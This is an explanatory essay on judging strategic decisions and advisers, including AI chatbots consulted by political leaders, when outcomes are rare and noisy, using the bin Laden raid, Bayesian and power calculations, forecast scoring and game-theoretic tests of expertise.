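# Measuring the quality of strategic decisions that are rare and cannot be replayed

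## Why one result says little about a decision

A strategic decision, such as going to war or buying a rival firm, commits a government, an army or a company to a course that it cannot easily reverse. According to *Achieving Quality in Strategic Decisions*, a chapter in a handbook for managers, such decisions usually have long-term and uncertain consequences, tie up major resources permanently, and involve people whose beliefs and interests differ.

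Leaders seldom make these decisions alone. They have advisers, meaning any person or AI system that recommends an option or supplies a judgment to the decision-maker. In 2026 President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea published an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini during a political dispute. His office said he used it to check legal facts, not to make government decisions. President Trump said he uses AI too, but when reporters asked how, he replied, "I don't want to tell you that" (Han, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, 2026). Lawmakers in Washington have since questioned his reported reliance on a chatbot in foreign policy, warning that its answers could be inaccurate or manipulated (Digital Journal, *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?*, 2026).

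Whether an adviser of either kind improves a leader's decisions is hard to find out, and the difficulty is much older than AI.

### The decision and its outcome

Decision analysts, who study how people should choose under uncertainty, distinguish the quality of a decision from its outcome. Decision quality is how good the choice was given what the decider could know, and what they valued, at the time. The outcome is what happened next. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote that "A decision is therefore a bet", in a passage that Baron and Hershey (1988) quote in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. His point was that the stakes and the odds make a bet good or bad, regardless of who wins.

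Suppose 200 leaders face the same two options, and 100 choose each. The sound option succeeds 70% of the time and the poor one 40%, and success is worth the same either way. The names for the four combinations of choice and result come from *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), an Amstat News column for statisticians. On average, the leaders' results are as follows.

| | Good result | Bad result |
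|---|---|---|
| Sound option | 70 ("deserved win") | 30 ("bad beat") |
| Poor option | 40 ("dumb luck") | 60 ("just deserts") |

An evaluator who called every success a good decision and every failure a bad one would misjudge 70 of the 200 leaders. Tossing a coin would misjudge about 100, so results do carry some information. They carry less than most people expect. Take a single leader, and start from even odds that this leader chose the sound option. After a success, Bayes' rule gives

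P(sound | success) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.35 / 0.55 ≈ 0.64

The table gives the same number, since 70 of the 110 successes belong to leaders who chose well. A failure lowers the probability that the leader chose well to 33%, because only 30 of the 90 failures belong to such leaders. People who disagreed beforehand will mostly still disagree after seeing the result. A supporter who was 80% sure that the leader had chosen well moves up to 88% after a success, while a critic who began at 20% moves up to 30%.

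Thirty points is also a large gap between two options. If the success rates were 55% and 50%, one success would raise the probability that the decision-maker had chosen the better option from 50% to only 52%.

*How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Time article reporting that in December 2025 Trump asked Elon Musk's chatbot Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many would likely celebrate. The next month US forces seized Maduro, and crowds celebrated. Officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious. But a correct answer is weak evidence that an adviser is good if a worse adviser would probably have given it too. If a good adviser gets such a question right 95% of the time and a mediocre one 85%, and an adviser is equally likely to be either, one correct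 answer raises the probability that the adviser is good from 50% to only 53%. Grok also predicted only how Venezuelans would react, and whether seizing Maduro was wise depends on much more than that.

It can still be rational to consider results. Baron and Hershey describe two situations in which an outcome is fair evidence. In the first, the evaluator does not know what the decider knew, and a bad result may suggest that the decider had grounds for worry. In the second, similar decisions recur, and the evaluator can use each result to help estimate the odds of the next, much as someone can draw cards from an unfamiliar deck to estimate how many are red. But once the evaluator knows everything the decider knew, including the odds, the result provides no further evidence about the quality of the decision. People let it sway them even then, an error psychologists call outcome bias.

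### Four obstacles in one real decision

In April 2011 President Obama had to decide what to do about a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where the CIA thought Osama bin Laden might be living, though nobody had a photograph of him there. Graham Allison, in Time's *How It Went Down*, lists four ways of attacking: a joint operation with Pakistan, a drone strike, an air raid by B-2 bombers, and a raid by Navy SEALs. Obama could also wait for better evidence. His advisers disagreed about the chance that the man in the compound was bin Laden. Leon Panetta, the CIA director, put it highest, at 80%. His deputy, Michael Morell, put it at 60%, Michael Leiter of the National Counterterrorism Center at 40%, and others lower still. Obama called it "a 55/45 situation" three days after the raid, in the American Presidency Project's *Interview With Steve Kroft on CBS "60 Minutes"* (2011). He sent the SEALs,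 who found bin Laden and killed him.

The result was a success by almost any standard, but it doesn't settle whether the decision was good. There are few comparable cases, chance affects results, effects are delayed, and no one can observe what would have happened under a different decision.

Obama had few precedents for the bin Laden raid. He said that he had thought about the failed rescue of American hostages in Iran in 1980 and about "Black Hawk Down", the disastrous 1993 raid in Somalia. US special forces had raided plenty of houses and "had this process down pretty much pat", as their commander, Admiral William McRaven, recalled in an oral history quoted in Perry's *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid*. But their experience was in carrying out assaults, and presidents rarely have to decide whether to land troops unannounced in a partner country on circumstantial evidence. Friedman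 (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who thinks he has a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses. The loss alone doesn't show whether his judgment was flawed or he was unlucky. The standard remedy is to collect all the battles to which generals gave a 70% chance and count how many they won, but important events are rare, officials seldom state a number, and governments classify the judgments that matter most. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn from rare events.

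Results also depend on noise, which is everything that affects the result but has no bearing on the quality of the choice. By Obama's own odds, the same meetings and evidence would have sent the SEALs to the wrong man's house 45 times in 100. Six days before the raid, as Allison recounts in Time, The New York Times reported on leaked files, one of which connected bin Laden's courier with Abbottabad. If bin Laden's guards had read them closely, the house might have been empty. On the night of the raid, the temperature in the compound differed from that at the rehearsals, and one helicopter came down badly and struck a wall, but the pilot kept it upright. Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that this pilot "literally saved the mission". Obama, worried by the memory of 1980, had also added two helicopters with 24 more SEALs as a reserve. An evaluator who knows only that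 the raid worked cannot tell how much of the credit belongs to that precaution and how much to luck.

The verdict on a decision can depend on when it is judged, because its results arrive at different times. The US government knew within hours that bin Laden was dead. The war in Afghanistan went on for another decade and ended, as Perry notes, without an American victory over the Taliban. Some harms took longer to measure. In July 2011 Pakistanis learnt that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its search for bin Laden, and the Taliban used the news in propaganda against vaccines. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, estimated that vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in the districts where Islamist parties had the most support, relative to those where they had the least. This harm came from the search rather than from the choice of a raid over a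 bomb, but anyone who judged the whole campaign against bin Laden in May 2011 would have left it out.

Even without the other obstacles, nobody could observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had the leader taken a different option. James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, preferred an air strike, and Vice President Biden thought the risks of acting outweighed the benefits, according to Time. The raid's success doesn't show that either was wrong. A bomb might also have killed bin Laden, and waiting a month might have settled whether he was there, or he might have left by then. *What's a Good Decision?* (ELITE Leadership Institute, 2016) points out that managers, too, see only the results of the alternative they chose. Babichenko (2026), whose *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* uses geopolitics as its main example, notes that after a bad result,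 a decision maker can always argue publicly that the alternative would have been worse.

Even the record of who advised what can be unclear. In Allison's account, Robert Gates, the defense secretary, voted against the raid at the final meeting. Gates recalled that his undersecretaries then changed his mind and that he called the White House to support it. Anyone scoring Gates as an adviser would have to choose which recommendation to count. Obama seems to have understood that a good outcome could make him overrate his own judgment. Asked how much of the decision was gut instinct, he answered that "if it works, then you think, 'Boy, I had good instincts.'"

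### What it means for advice to help

Judging an adviser takes one more step than judging a decision. Advice improved a leader's judgment if the leader chose better with it than the same leader would have chosen without it:

improvement = expected value of the choice made with help − expected value of the choice made without it

Expected value here means the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability given what people could know at the time. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the sound option from the earlier example is worth 0.7 and the poor one 0.4. An adviser who moves a leader from the poor option to the sound one adds 0.3. If the leader would have picked the sound option anyway, the adviser adds nothing, even if it succeeds. An adviser who talks the leader out of the sound option and into the poor one subtracts 0.3, but will still get credit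 for a success four times in ten.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, write D(1) for the decision made with an AI recommendation and D(0) for the decision made without one. Only one of them occurs in any single case. Trump cannot go back and consider Maduro without having heard from Grok. Asking leaders to write down a provisional choice before they see the advice helps a little, but a provisional choice is not the one they would have reached after another week of thinking and talking to other people. We therefore observe neither the choice the leader would have made without the advice nor the result of the option the leader rejected.

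When decisions come in large numbers, researchers can overcome the first gap on average. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a randomly chosen subset, the judge saw a computed risk score and a recommendation on whether to demand cash bail. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it, but the share of wrong decisions did not change. The researchers could establish this by comparing those hearings with the ones the judge decided without the score. Obama decided on the Abbottabad raid only once, so no such comparison is possible for that decision.

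### Same facts, different verdicts

Decision quality depends on what the decider valued, so two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a decision was good. In a simplified version of the raid, there is a 55% chance of success and a 45% chance of failure. Someone who thinks failure would be as bad as success would be good finds the raid worth doing (0.55 − 0.45 = +0.10), while someone who thinks failure would be twice as bad does not (0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35). The raid is worth doing only if failure counts less than about 1.2 times as heavily as success, and intelligence reports can't determine how heavily a president should weigh failure.

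The real disagreements were partly of this kind. Gates stressed the danger that Pakistan would capture or kill American commandos. The B-2 plan put no soldiers on the ground, but its 32 bombs of 2,000 pounds each would have killed the roughly 20 women and children in the compound, and perhaps neighbours. Government lawyers were prepared to call such deaths lawful, but the Anchorage Daily News (2015) reported that Tom Donilon, the national security adviser, called the deaths of "completely innocent people" a key factor in the decision not to bomb. An official who gave those lives less weight could have accepted the same forecasts and still preferred to bomb.

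Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that advisers should keep estimates of how likely an outcome is separate from judgments of how good or bad it would be. An analyst who lowers the estimated odds of finding bin Laden for fear of a failed raid lets a preference distort a factual estimate. Caution belongs in the weighing of outcomes. Evaluators must likewise say whose values their verdict uses. A citizen can legitimately object to a president's priorities, but that is different from saying that the president chose badly by those priorities.

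### Ways of measuring

Outcome-based evaluation judges a decision or an adviser by the results that followed, and it runs into all four obstacles. Process-based evaluation looks at how the leader reached the decision, such as the options, evidence and risks considered. It can begin before the result is known, but when it is done afterwards, knowing the result can distort the judgment. Perry, for example, praises Obama's "meticulous process", with its backup plans and its welcome for dissent, but she wrote fifteen years after the raid had worked. Some professional poker players have a rule to prevent this, according to Amstat News. They describe a difficult hand to one another without revealing what they did or how the hand turned out.

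A third approach uses a proxy task, one that researchers can score often and that stands in for one they cannot. Forecasting is the usual choice. Researchers commonly grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. On whether bin Laden was in the compound, two of Obama's advisers would have scored:

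- Panetta, who said 80%: (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04
- Leiter, who said 40%: (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36

If the tall man in the courtyard had not been bin Laden, Panetta's Brier score would have been 0.64 and Leiter's 0.16, where lower is better. A Brier score on one question is as weak a piece of evidence as any other single result, and it becomes useful only over many questions.

A well-calibrated person's stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 90% of the statements they call 90% likely are true. Friedman surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, asking them to estimate the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. When they said 90%, the statements were true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 anyone can get by answering 50% to every question. The officials answered quickly, so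 the survey measured their intuition, not judgments informed by weeks of staff work. Even a good score on such questions would not show whether an official can choose well between a raid and a bomb.

All of these methods need enough cases. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size, and in a small sample an effective treatment can look like a failure. Suppose an adviser raises the share of leaders who pick the sound option from 50% to 60%, which would be a considerable achievement. If the sound option succeeds 70% of the time and the poor one 40%, the overall success rate rises only from 55% to 58%. A study of twenty advised and twenty unadvised leaders would almost certainly miss that difference, but this would not prove the advice useless.

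## How many decisions it takes to tell skill from luck

If an adviser raises leaders' success rate from 55% to 58%, a study of twenty advised and twenty unadvised leaders has only about a 5% chance of detecting the improvement. That is about the same as the chance of a false positive if the adviser made no difference. For an 80% chance of detection, researchers would need about 4,280 leaders in each group.

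That number is so large partly because success is an unreliable sign of a sound choice. The calculation is easier to follow in a simpler case, where someone can eventually find out whether each piece of advice was right.

### Deriving the numbers

Suppose an adviser repeatedly recommends one of two options, exactly one of which is right. A guesser would be right 50% of the time, and this adviser is right 60% of the time. Researchers conventionally test for such a difference at the 5% level, which means they accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. They also aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. They can calculate the number of decisions they need, n, in four steps.

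1. A guesser's share of right answers varies by chance around 0.5. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 0.5/√n.
2. Only 5% of guessers land more than 1.96 standard errors away from 0.5. The adviser therefore has to score above 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√n, which is 0.5 + 0.980/√n.
3. The 60% adviser's share varies around 0.6, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / n) = 0.490/√n. The adviser will pass the threshold 80% of the time if it lies 0.84 standard errors below 0.6, at 0.6 − 0.412/√n.
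4. Setting the two expressions equal gives 0.1 × √n = 0.980 + 0.412 = 1.392. So √n is about 13.92, and n is about 194.

To pass the test, the adviser would have to be right about 111 times in those 194 decisions. A leader who made five strategic decisions a year would need almost 39 years to collect them. Over twenty decisions, the adviser would have to be right at least 15 times, and an adviser who is right 60% of the time has only about a 13% chance of doing that.

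Telling two advisers apart by their records takes more, because both records now vary by chance. If one adviser is right 60% of the time and the other 50%, the number of decisions needed for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

or 770 in total. A leader who wants to know whether an AI system gives better advice than the present staff faces this calculation, since nobody knows in advance how often the staff are right.

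The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two success rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of leaders needed. Noisy results therefore require many more leaders, because noise narrows the gap. Success rates of 58% and 55% give the 4,280 leaders per group.

### Odds after ten decisions

A leader doesn't have to wait for a result to become statistically significant. Bayes' rule allows any record, however short, to shift the odds between two hypotheses. If the choice is between a 60% adviser and a 50% one, each right answer multiplies the odds in favour of the better adviser by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Eight right answers in ten give

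1.2⁸ × 0.8² ≈ 2.75

Eight right out of ten, a record most people would find impressive, favours an adviser who is right 60% of the time over one who is right 50% of the time by only 2.75 to 1. A leader who began at even odds should now be 73% confident that the adviser is the better kind, and one who began at 10% should be 23% confident. Eight out of ten is also a lucky score for a 60% adviser. The expected score, six out of ten, favours the better adviser by 1.22 to 1, which is hardly any evidence.

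Evidence builds up because the factors multiply. Starting from even odds, a leader whose adviser really is right 60% of the time would need about 146 decisions, on average, to become 95% confident that the adviser is skilled. The Bayesian method lets the leader use partial evidence along the way, but it needs about as long a record as the significance test does to come close to settling the question.

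### Choosing the best record out of many

These odds apply to an adviser the leader picked before looking at the record. Usually, though, an adviser attracts attention because the record is good.

If 1,000 advisers all decided by tossing a coin, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times out of ten. The chance that at least one of them is right all ten times is 1 − (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 62%. To keep the chance that any of them succeeds by luck below 5%, a leader would have to require fifteen right answers in a row. If 100 of the advisers were instead skilled enough to be right 60% of the time, they would produce 0.6 perfect ten-decision records on average, and the 900 coin-tossers would produce 0.9. An adviser with a perfect record would then have only about a 41% chance of being skilled.

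In some contests, the most skilled contestants have almost no chance of coming first. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament in which 300 contestants gave probabilities for 100 events and received a penalty equal to the squared error. Their typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The most likely winner ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

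This happens because the best forecasters all give nearly the same probabilities and so get nearly the same score, while worse forecasters' scores are more spread out. If every event has a 50% chance, a perfect forecaster always says 50% and gets exactly 25 penalty points over 100 events. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random gets 26 on average, but with a standard deviation of about 1, so they beat the perfect forecaster around 15% of the time. Among hundreds of contestants, several will be that lucky. The effect weakened when Aldous made even the best contestants err by 15 percentage points. It also depends on contestants making independent errors, but real forecasters who read the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction.

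Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu's 2012 model gives a different reason to distrust the very best records. Liu and Tsay (2023) explain in *A normative theory of luck* that results in this model depend on merit and on how strongly early luck reinforces itself. Because people differ less in merit than in the strength of that reinforcement, the top performers are mostly people whose early luck strongly reinforced itself, and those just below them have the highest average merit. Liu and Tsay illustrate this with 8,297 acts in the American pop charts from 1980 to 2008. When an act reached the top 20, its next single typically peaked between 40th and 45th place. Acts that peaked between 22nd and 30th did best with their next single.

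Advisers may benefit from similar reinforcement. If an adviser's first bold prediction comes true, the leader might give them more time and better access to intelligence, which would make later successes easier. But where early luck has no effect on later results, as with the coin-tossers, a longer run of right answers always makes skill more likely, so the model does not imply that good records are generally a bad sign.

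### Decisions that share the same luck

The figure of 194 is based on treating the decisions as independent, meaning that good luck in one doesn't make good luck in another more likely. Strategic decisions often aren't independent. An adviser might make twenty recommendations about one region that all depend on the oil price staying high, so most of them will succeed or fail together.

Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent decisions that would carry the same information. If the results of any two decisions have a correlation of r, the average of n results varies 1 + (n − 1)r times as much as it would without the correlation, measured by its variance. The effective sample size is therefore

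n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 20 decisions and a correlation (r) of 0.2, the effective number of decisions is 20/4.8, or about four. Making more decisions of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.2, a thousand decisions count as fewer than five. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to notice, limits the effective number to 100, so no record, however long, could be equivalent to 194 independent decisions.

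Real decisions are rarely all correlated to the same degree, so an evaluator learns more from a few decisions in each of many situations than from many decisions in one. If the 20 decisions came from ten unrelated crises, two from each, a correlation of 0.2 within each crisis would leave an effective sample of almost 17. The problem extends beyond governments. *Lucky or Good?* (2026), a paper on outcome noise, effective sample size and the attribution of skill, cites research on mutual funds, private equity and chief executives.

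### Disasters that have not happened yet

Counting right and wrong answers also treats all errors as equal, while some strategic errors are catastrophic. Suppose a leader has escalated confrontations 20 times on an adviser's recommendation, and none has led to war. If the true risk of war were 14% each time, the chance of 20 escalations without one would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 5% threshold, the record is therefore compatible with a risk of nearly 14% per escalation. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would require 299 escalations without a war.

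Even a record with no losses can hide advice that is bad on average. If each recommendation has a 95% chance of gaining one unit and a 5% chance of losing 30, following the advice loses an average of 0.55 units per decision. But the adviser still has a 36% chance of making 20 recommendations without a loss. Competition makes this problem worse. In a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March, which Liu and Tsay also describe, the top performer among a very large number of competitors is likely to be the one whose results vary most, regardless of average performance. A leader who hires the adviser with the biggest successes may therefore be hiring the one who takes the largest risks.

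One remedy is to correct results for the risk someone took to get them. Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels (2019), in *The fair reward problem*, distinguish raw outcomes from risk-adjusted ones and add a "prospective" measure of how well a system could adapt to new conditions. Both corrections make sense in principle, but they need an estimate of the risk of disaster. Twenty results without a disaster can't supply that estimate, so the evaluator has to get it from somewhere else, such as an analysis of how a confrontation could escalate.

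### Finer measures

The numbers so far come from a crude measure, and a better one might need fewer decisions. An adviser who gives probabilities supplies more information than one who only recommends an option. Aldous calls counting right and wrong predictions "an extremely inefficient procedure" for comparing forecasters.

Scoring probability forecasts, rather than counting right and wrong calls, can greatly reduce the number of forecasts needed to tell two advisers apart. Suppose two advisers forecast events that each have either a 90% or a 10% chance of happening. One adviser correctly says 90% or 10%, and the other says only 60% or 40%. Both always favor the more likely outcome, so counting how often each was right would never separate them. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.18, and comparing their scores would detect the difference with 80% power after about 32 events.

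This example is favourable because the events are fairly predictable and the advisers differ by 30 points. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) works through a harder case, where an event has a true probability of 50% and a forecaster is off by ten points. The error adds only 0.01 to the forecaster's expected Brier score, while luck on a single question typically moves the score by 0.1. Averaging over n questions divides the effect of luck by √n, so after 100 questions it is as large as the effect of the error. The forecaster then still has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probability, and this falls to 2% after 400 questions. Detecting the difference with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 785 questions.

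In 2010 MacKay won his mathematics department's tournament for predicting World Cup football matches. Over 64 matches, he finished 0.002 ahead of the head of department, who had been copying the bookmakers' odds. By MacKay's rule of thumb, the winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only if the margin is at least about 0.02, and he concluded that he had probably been lucky.

Nikos Bosse of Metaculus, a forecasting website, tested the same problem by simulation. He drew 1,000 true probabilities between 0 and 1, generated an outcome for each, and repeated this 1,000 times. One simulated forecaster always gave the true probability. The others gave it with random errors of different sizes, which Bosse added to the logarithm of the odds so that an error near certainty counted as much as one near 50%. At the highest noise level, a typical error would turn a forecast of 50% into 73% or 27%.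 He scored all the forecasters with the log score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. He then used a paired t-test, a standard test for differences between two sets of matched scores, to check whether the perfect forecaster did significantly better.

With 100 simulated questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the test found a significant difference less than half the time. Over 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time. A forecaster with half as much noise, whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. These figures are optimistic because the simulated questions were independent and one forecaster was perfect. Bosse points out that questions in a real tournament may be correlated, which would lower the effective sample size.

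Researchers need fewer decisions if both advisers advise on the same ones. If the 60% adviser and the 50% adviser agree on most decisions, and exactly one of them is right in 20% of cases, the number needed falls from 385 decisions each to about 155 shared ones. This works only if someone can find out whether the advice the leader rejected was right.

The largest documented reduction in sample size comes from poker, where luck in the cards can hide differences in skill. Testing the poker program Libratus against four professionals took 20 days, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026). *AIVAT* (2016), by Burch and colleagues, introduced a method that removes much of the luck. It estimates how much each chance event, such as the deal of a card, helped or hurt a player, and subtracts that amount from the player's winnings. When a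 player's strategy is known, it also averages over the other hands that player could have held while acting the same way. The correction cut the standard deviation of the results to a third, so researchers needed about a tenth as many games.

A tenfold reduction would cut the 385 decisions needed per adviser to about 39. But the method relies on knowing the rules of poker, the odds of each card and how at least one player chooses. To correct for luck in the bin Laden raid in the same way, an evaluator would need the probabilities that a helicopter comes down badly and that the pilot keeps it upright, along with the value of the mission before and after these events. People could disagree about these estimates in the same ways they disagree about the decision itself.

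### Prior knowledge and larger differences

A leader may also have evidence about an adviser before the first decision. Suppose past experience with similar advisers justifies 80% confidence that this one is right 60% of the time, and the only alternative is that the adviser is guessing. If the adviser is in fact right 60% of the time, the leader will reach 95% confidence after about 77 decisions on average, compared with 146 for a leader who starts at 50%. A leader who starts at 10% will need about 255.

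Good prior knowledge can halve the number of decisions needed, but it has to come from evidence separate from the adviser's record. If the adviser is only guessing, the record will take about 68 decisions on average to lower the leader's confidence in the adviser's skill from 80% to 50%, and until then the prior would do more harm than good.

Larger differences in skill save much more. The following figures use the same formulas as before.

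| How often the adviser is right | Decisions needed to show that the adviser beats guessing | Decisions needed for each adviser in a comparison with a 50% adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,562 |
| 60% | 194 | 385 |
| 70% | 47 | 91 |
| 80% | 20 | 36 |

Aldous found a similar pattern for probability forecasts. Over 100 questions, a forecaster whose typical error was five percentage points smaller than a rival's scored better about three times in four, and one whose error was ten points smaller scored better about nine times in ten.

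A leader could hope to notice, within a career, an adviser who is right 80% of the time when others are only guessing. One reason to doubt that senior advisers usually differ this much is that they have already been selected for skill. In a 1977 model by March, described by Liu and Tsay, people who survive several rounds of the same selection are all highly skilled and therefore differ little from one another. Advisers who reach a president or a chief executive have passed many such rounds. An AI system has not been through this selection, so its skill could differ more from theirs, in either direction.

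The second reason is that noise in the results limits how much skill can raise an adviser's success rate. In the earlier example of a sound and a poor option, a perfect adviser would succeed 70% of the time, and one who chose at random would succeed 55% of the time. Although this is the largest possible advantage over guessing, an evaluator who saw only successes and failures would need about 160 decisions from each adviser to tell the two apart.

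A reader of Bosse's post asked whether it matters which forecaster is better if 100 questions can't separate them. Bosse answered that being consistently off by ten percentage points does matter, and that even a gap that large is hard to detect. Small differences in skill also matter in strategic decisions because the stakes are high. If success is worth $10 billion more than failure, an adviser who raises the chance of success by three percentage points adds $300 million to the expected value of each decision, but it would take thousands of decisions to see the improvement in the results.

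## What can be learned when the rejected advice is never tried

Even thousands of decisions may not show whether a leader should have listened to an adviser, because the leader's choices determine which results anyone sees. Babichenko constructs a case in which no record, however long, could show this.

A leader repeatedly chooses between a safe option, which is always worth 2, and a risky one, which is worth 3 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. Each time, an adviser recommends one of them. Both honestly pick what they think best, and the decisions fall equally into three groups:

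- The leader and the adviser both prefer the safe option.
- Both prefer the risky option, and it succeeds 80% of the time.
- The adviser recommends the risky option, but the leader takes the safe one.

If the adviser is better informed, the risky option might have succeeded in 80% of the disputed decisions and been worth 2.6 on average instead of 2. If the leader is better informed, it might have succeeded in only 40% of them and been worth 1.8 on average. Both situations produce the same record because nobody takes the risky option in the disputed cases.

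An evaluator can get further by changing the incentives of the leader and the adviser, or by letting chance make some of the choices.

### A test for the better-informed party

In Babichenko's model, the public watches a leader and an adviser, such as a government and its opposition, and eventually picks one of them. Both care only about being picked. One of them knows everything the other knows, plus something that would sometimes change the decision. The public scores each decision by a simple rule. With two options, the score is

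- +u if the leader and the adviser chose the same option
- −u if they chose different ones

where u is the value of the result the leader got, on a scale that starts at 1. With n options, the score for a mismatch is −u/(n − 1), because matching gets harder as options are added. The public picks the leader if the long-run average is zero or more, and the adviser if it is negative. The leader therefore tries to match the adviser, and the adviser tries to differ.

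Babichenko proves that this rule identifies the better-informed party in the long run, provided both commit to a choice at the same time. The reason is clearest when both know that one option is worth 9 and the other 1, which gives the following scores.

| | Adviser names the better option | Adviser names the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| Leader takes the better option | +9 | −9 |
| Leader takes the worse option | −1 | +1 |

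A leader who always took the better option would lose, because the adviser would always name the other one. The leader's only safe strategy is to take the better option one time in ten, at random. The average score is then zero whether the adviser names the better option (0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1) or the worse one (−0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1). In general, the leader should choose each option with a probability inversely proportional to its expected value.

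A leader who knows at least as much as the adviser can always keep the average at zero this way, which is enough to win. This doesn't work for a leader who knows less, because the right probabilities depend on which option is better. Suppose one option is worth 9 and the other 1, either is equally likely to be the better one, and only the adviser knows which it is. The leader can do no better than toss a coin. The adviser then names the option worth 1, so the leader scores +1 half the time and −9 the other half, for an average of −4, and the adviser wins.

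The test can also stop after a fixed number of decisions, T, with a slightly more lenient threshold for the leader. Babichenko's proof for a better-informed adviser applies once T reaches 16/δ⁴, where δ is the adviser's average advantage per decision. An advantage of half a point requires 256 decisions, and an advantage of a tenth of a point requires 160,000. The model assumes that one side knows everything the other does. A president's staff and an AI system would each know things the other doesn't, so the theorem doesn't establish which of them the test would pick.

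### What the test costs

In the example with options worth 9 and 1, the leader knows which option is better and takes the worse one nine times in ten. The public gets an average of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 per decision, although 9 was available every time. A coin toss would have averaged 5. The advice isn't useful either, since the adviser is trying to avoid a match rather than to help.

Other scoring rules do better than this one, but Babichenko shows that with two options, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed party can guarantee more than half of the attainable value. The proof uses a safe option and a risky one. Suppose the safe option is worth 100, while the risky one is worth 1,000,000 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. If the chance of success is 1%, the risky option is worth about 10,000 on average, and the leader should take it. If the chance is zero, the leader should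 play safe. But any test that identifies the better-informed party forces the leader to choose at random, with odds that change only gradually as the chance of success changes. A leader who takes the risk at least half the time when the chance is 1% will still take it almost half the time when the chance is zero. In one situation or the other, the leader gets only about half of the available value.

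The public can avoid this loss by testing rarely. It could apply the scoring rule only to decisions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and reward the leader for good results in all the others. Over 10,000 decisions, only 100 would be tests, so the average loss per decision would become negligible. But a leader who makes 20 strategic decisions would face only four tests, which is far too few to identify anyone.

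### When one side reacts to the other

If the adviser speaks after the leader has chosen, the adviser can disagree every time. Every score is then negative, and the adviser wins without knowing anything. Babichenko proves that no other scoring test solves this problem in general, whichever side goes first. In real politics the adviser usually does speak second, because an opposition tends to respond to the government's decision instead of announcing its own choice at the same time.

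This is partly because a score can use the result of only one option. Suppose two options can each succeed or fail. Which is better depends on both chances of success, but a score based on one option's result reflects only that option's chance. When both sides commit at the same time, the leader's random choices make up for this, because the right odds of choosing each option depend on the expected values of both. Once the other side can see the choice before responding, choosing with the right odds no longer protects the leader.

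Babichenko found an exception for choices between a safe option of known value and a risky one, if the adviser speaks first. Whenever the leader takes the risk, the public can compare the result with the safe option's value, then blame the adviser for the difference if the advice was wrong or give credit if it was right. A better-informed adviser wins by giving the best advice. A better-informed leader wins by taking the risk whenever the adviser is mistaken and choosing the safe option otherwise. When the adviser wrongly recommends the risk, the leader therefore has to take a bad risk to show that the advice was bad.

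If the leader goes first, even this exception disappears. An adviser may know that the leader was wrong to choose the safe option but cannot prove it, because nobody will see how the risky option would have turned out.

### Older results on testing experts

Economists had already studied a related problem with forecasters, whose predictions anyone can eventually check. According to *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017), the statistician Dawid proposed testing weather forecasters on their calibration and showed that a true expert will never fail. However, someone who knows nothing can also pass the test.

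Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that this weakness extends well beyond calibration. His result, as restated in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013), covers any test that uses only the forecasts made and the events that followed. If a perfectly informed expert is likely to pass such a test, an ignorant one can choose forecasts that are also likely to pass, whatever happens.

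The proof uses a game in which an opponent, called Nature, sets the true probabilities and the forecaster tries to pass the test. If Nature had to reveal those probabilities first, the forecaster could repeat them and pass. The minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, implies that the forecaster can do just as well without seeing them, by drawing forecasts at random from a suitable distribution. This method works whatever probabilities Nature sets, so the forecaster needs no knowledge of the world to pass.

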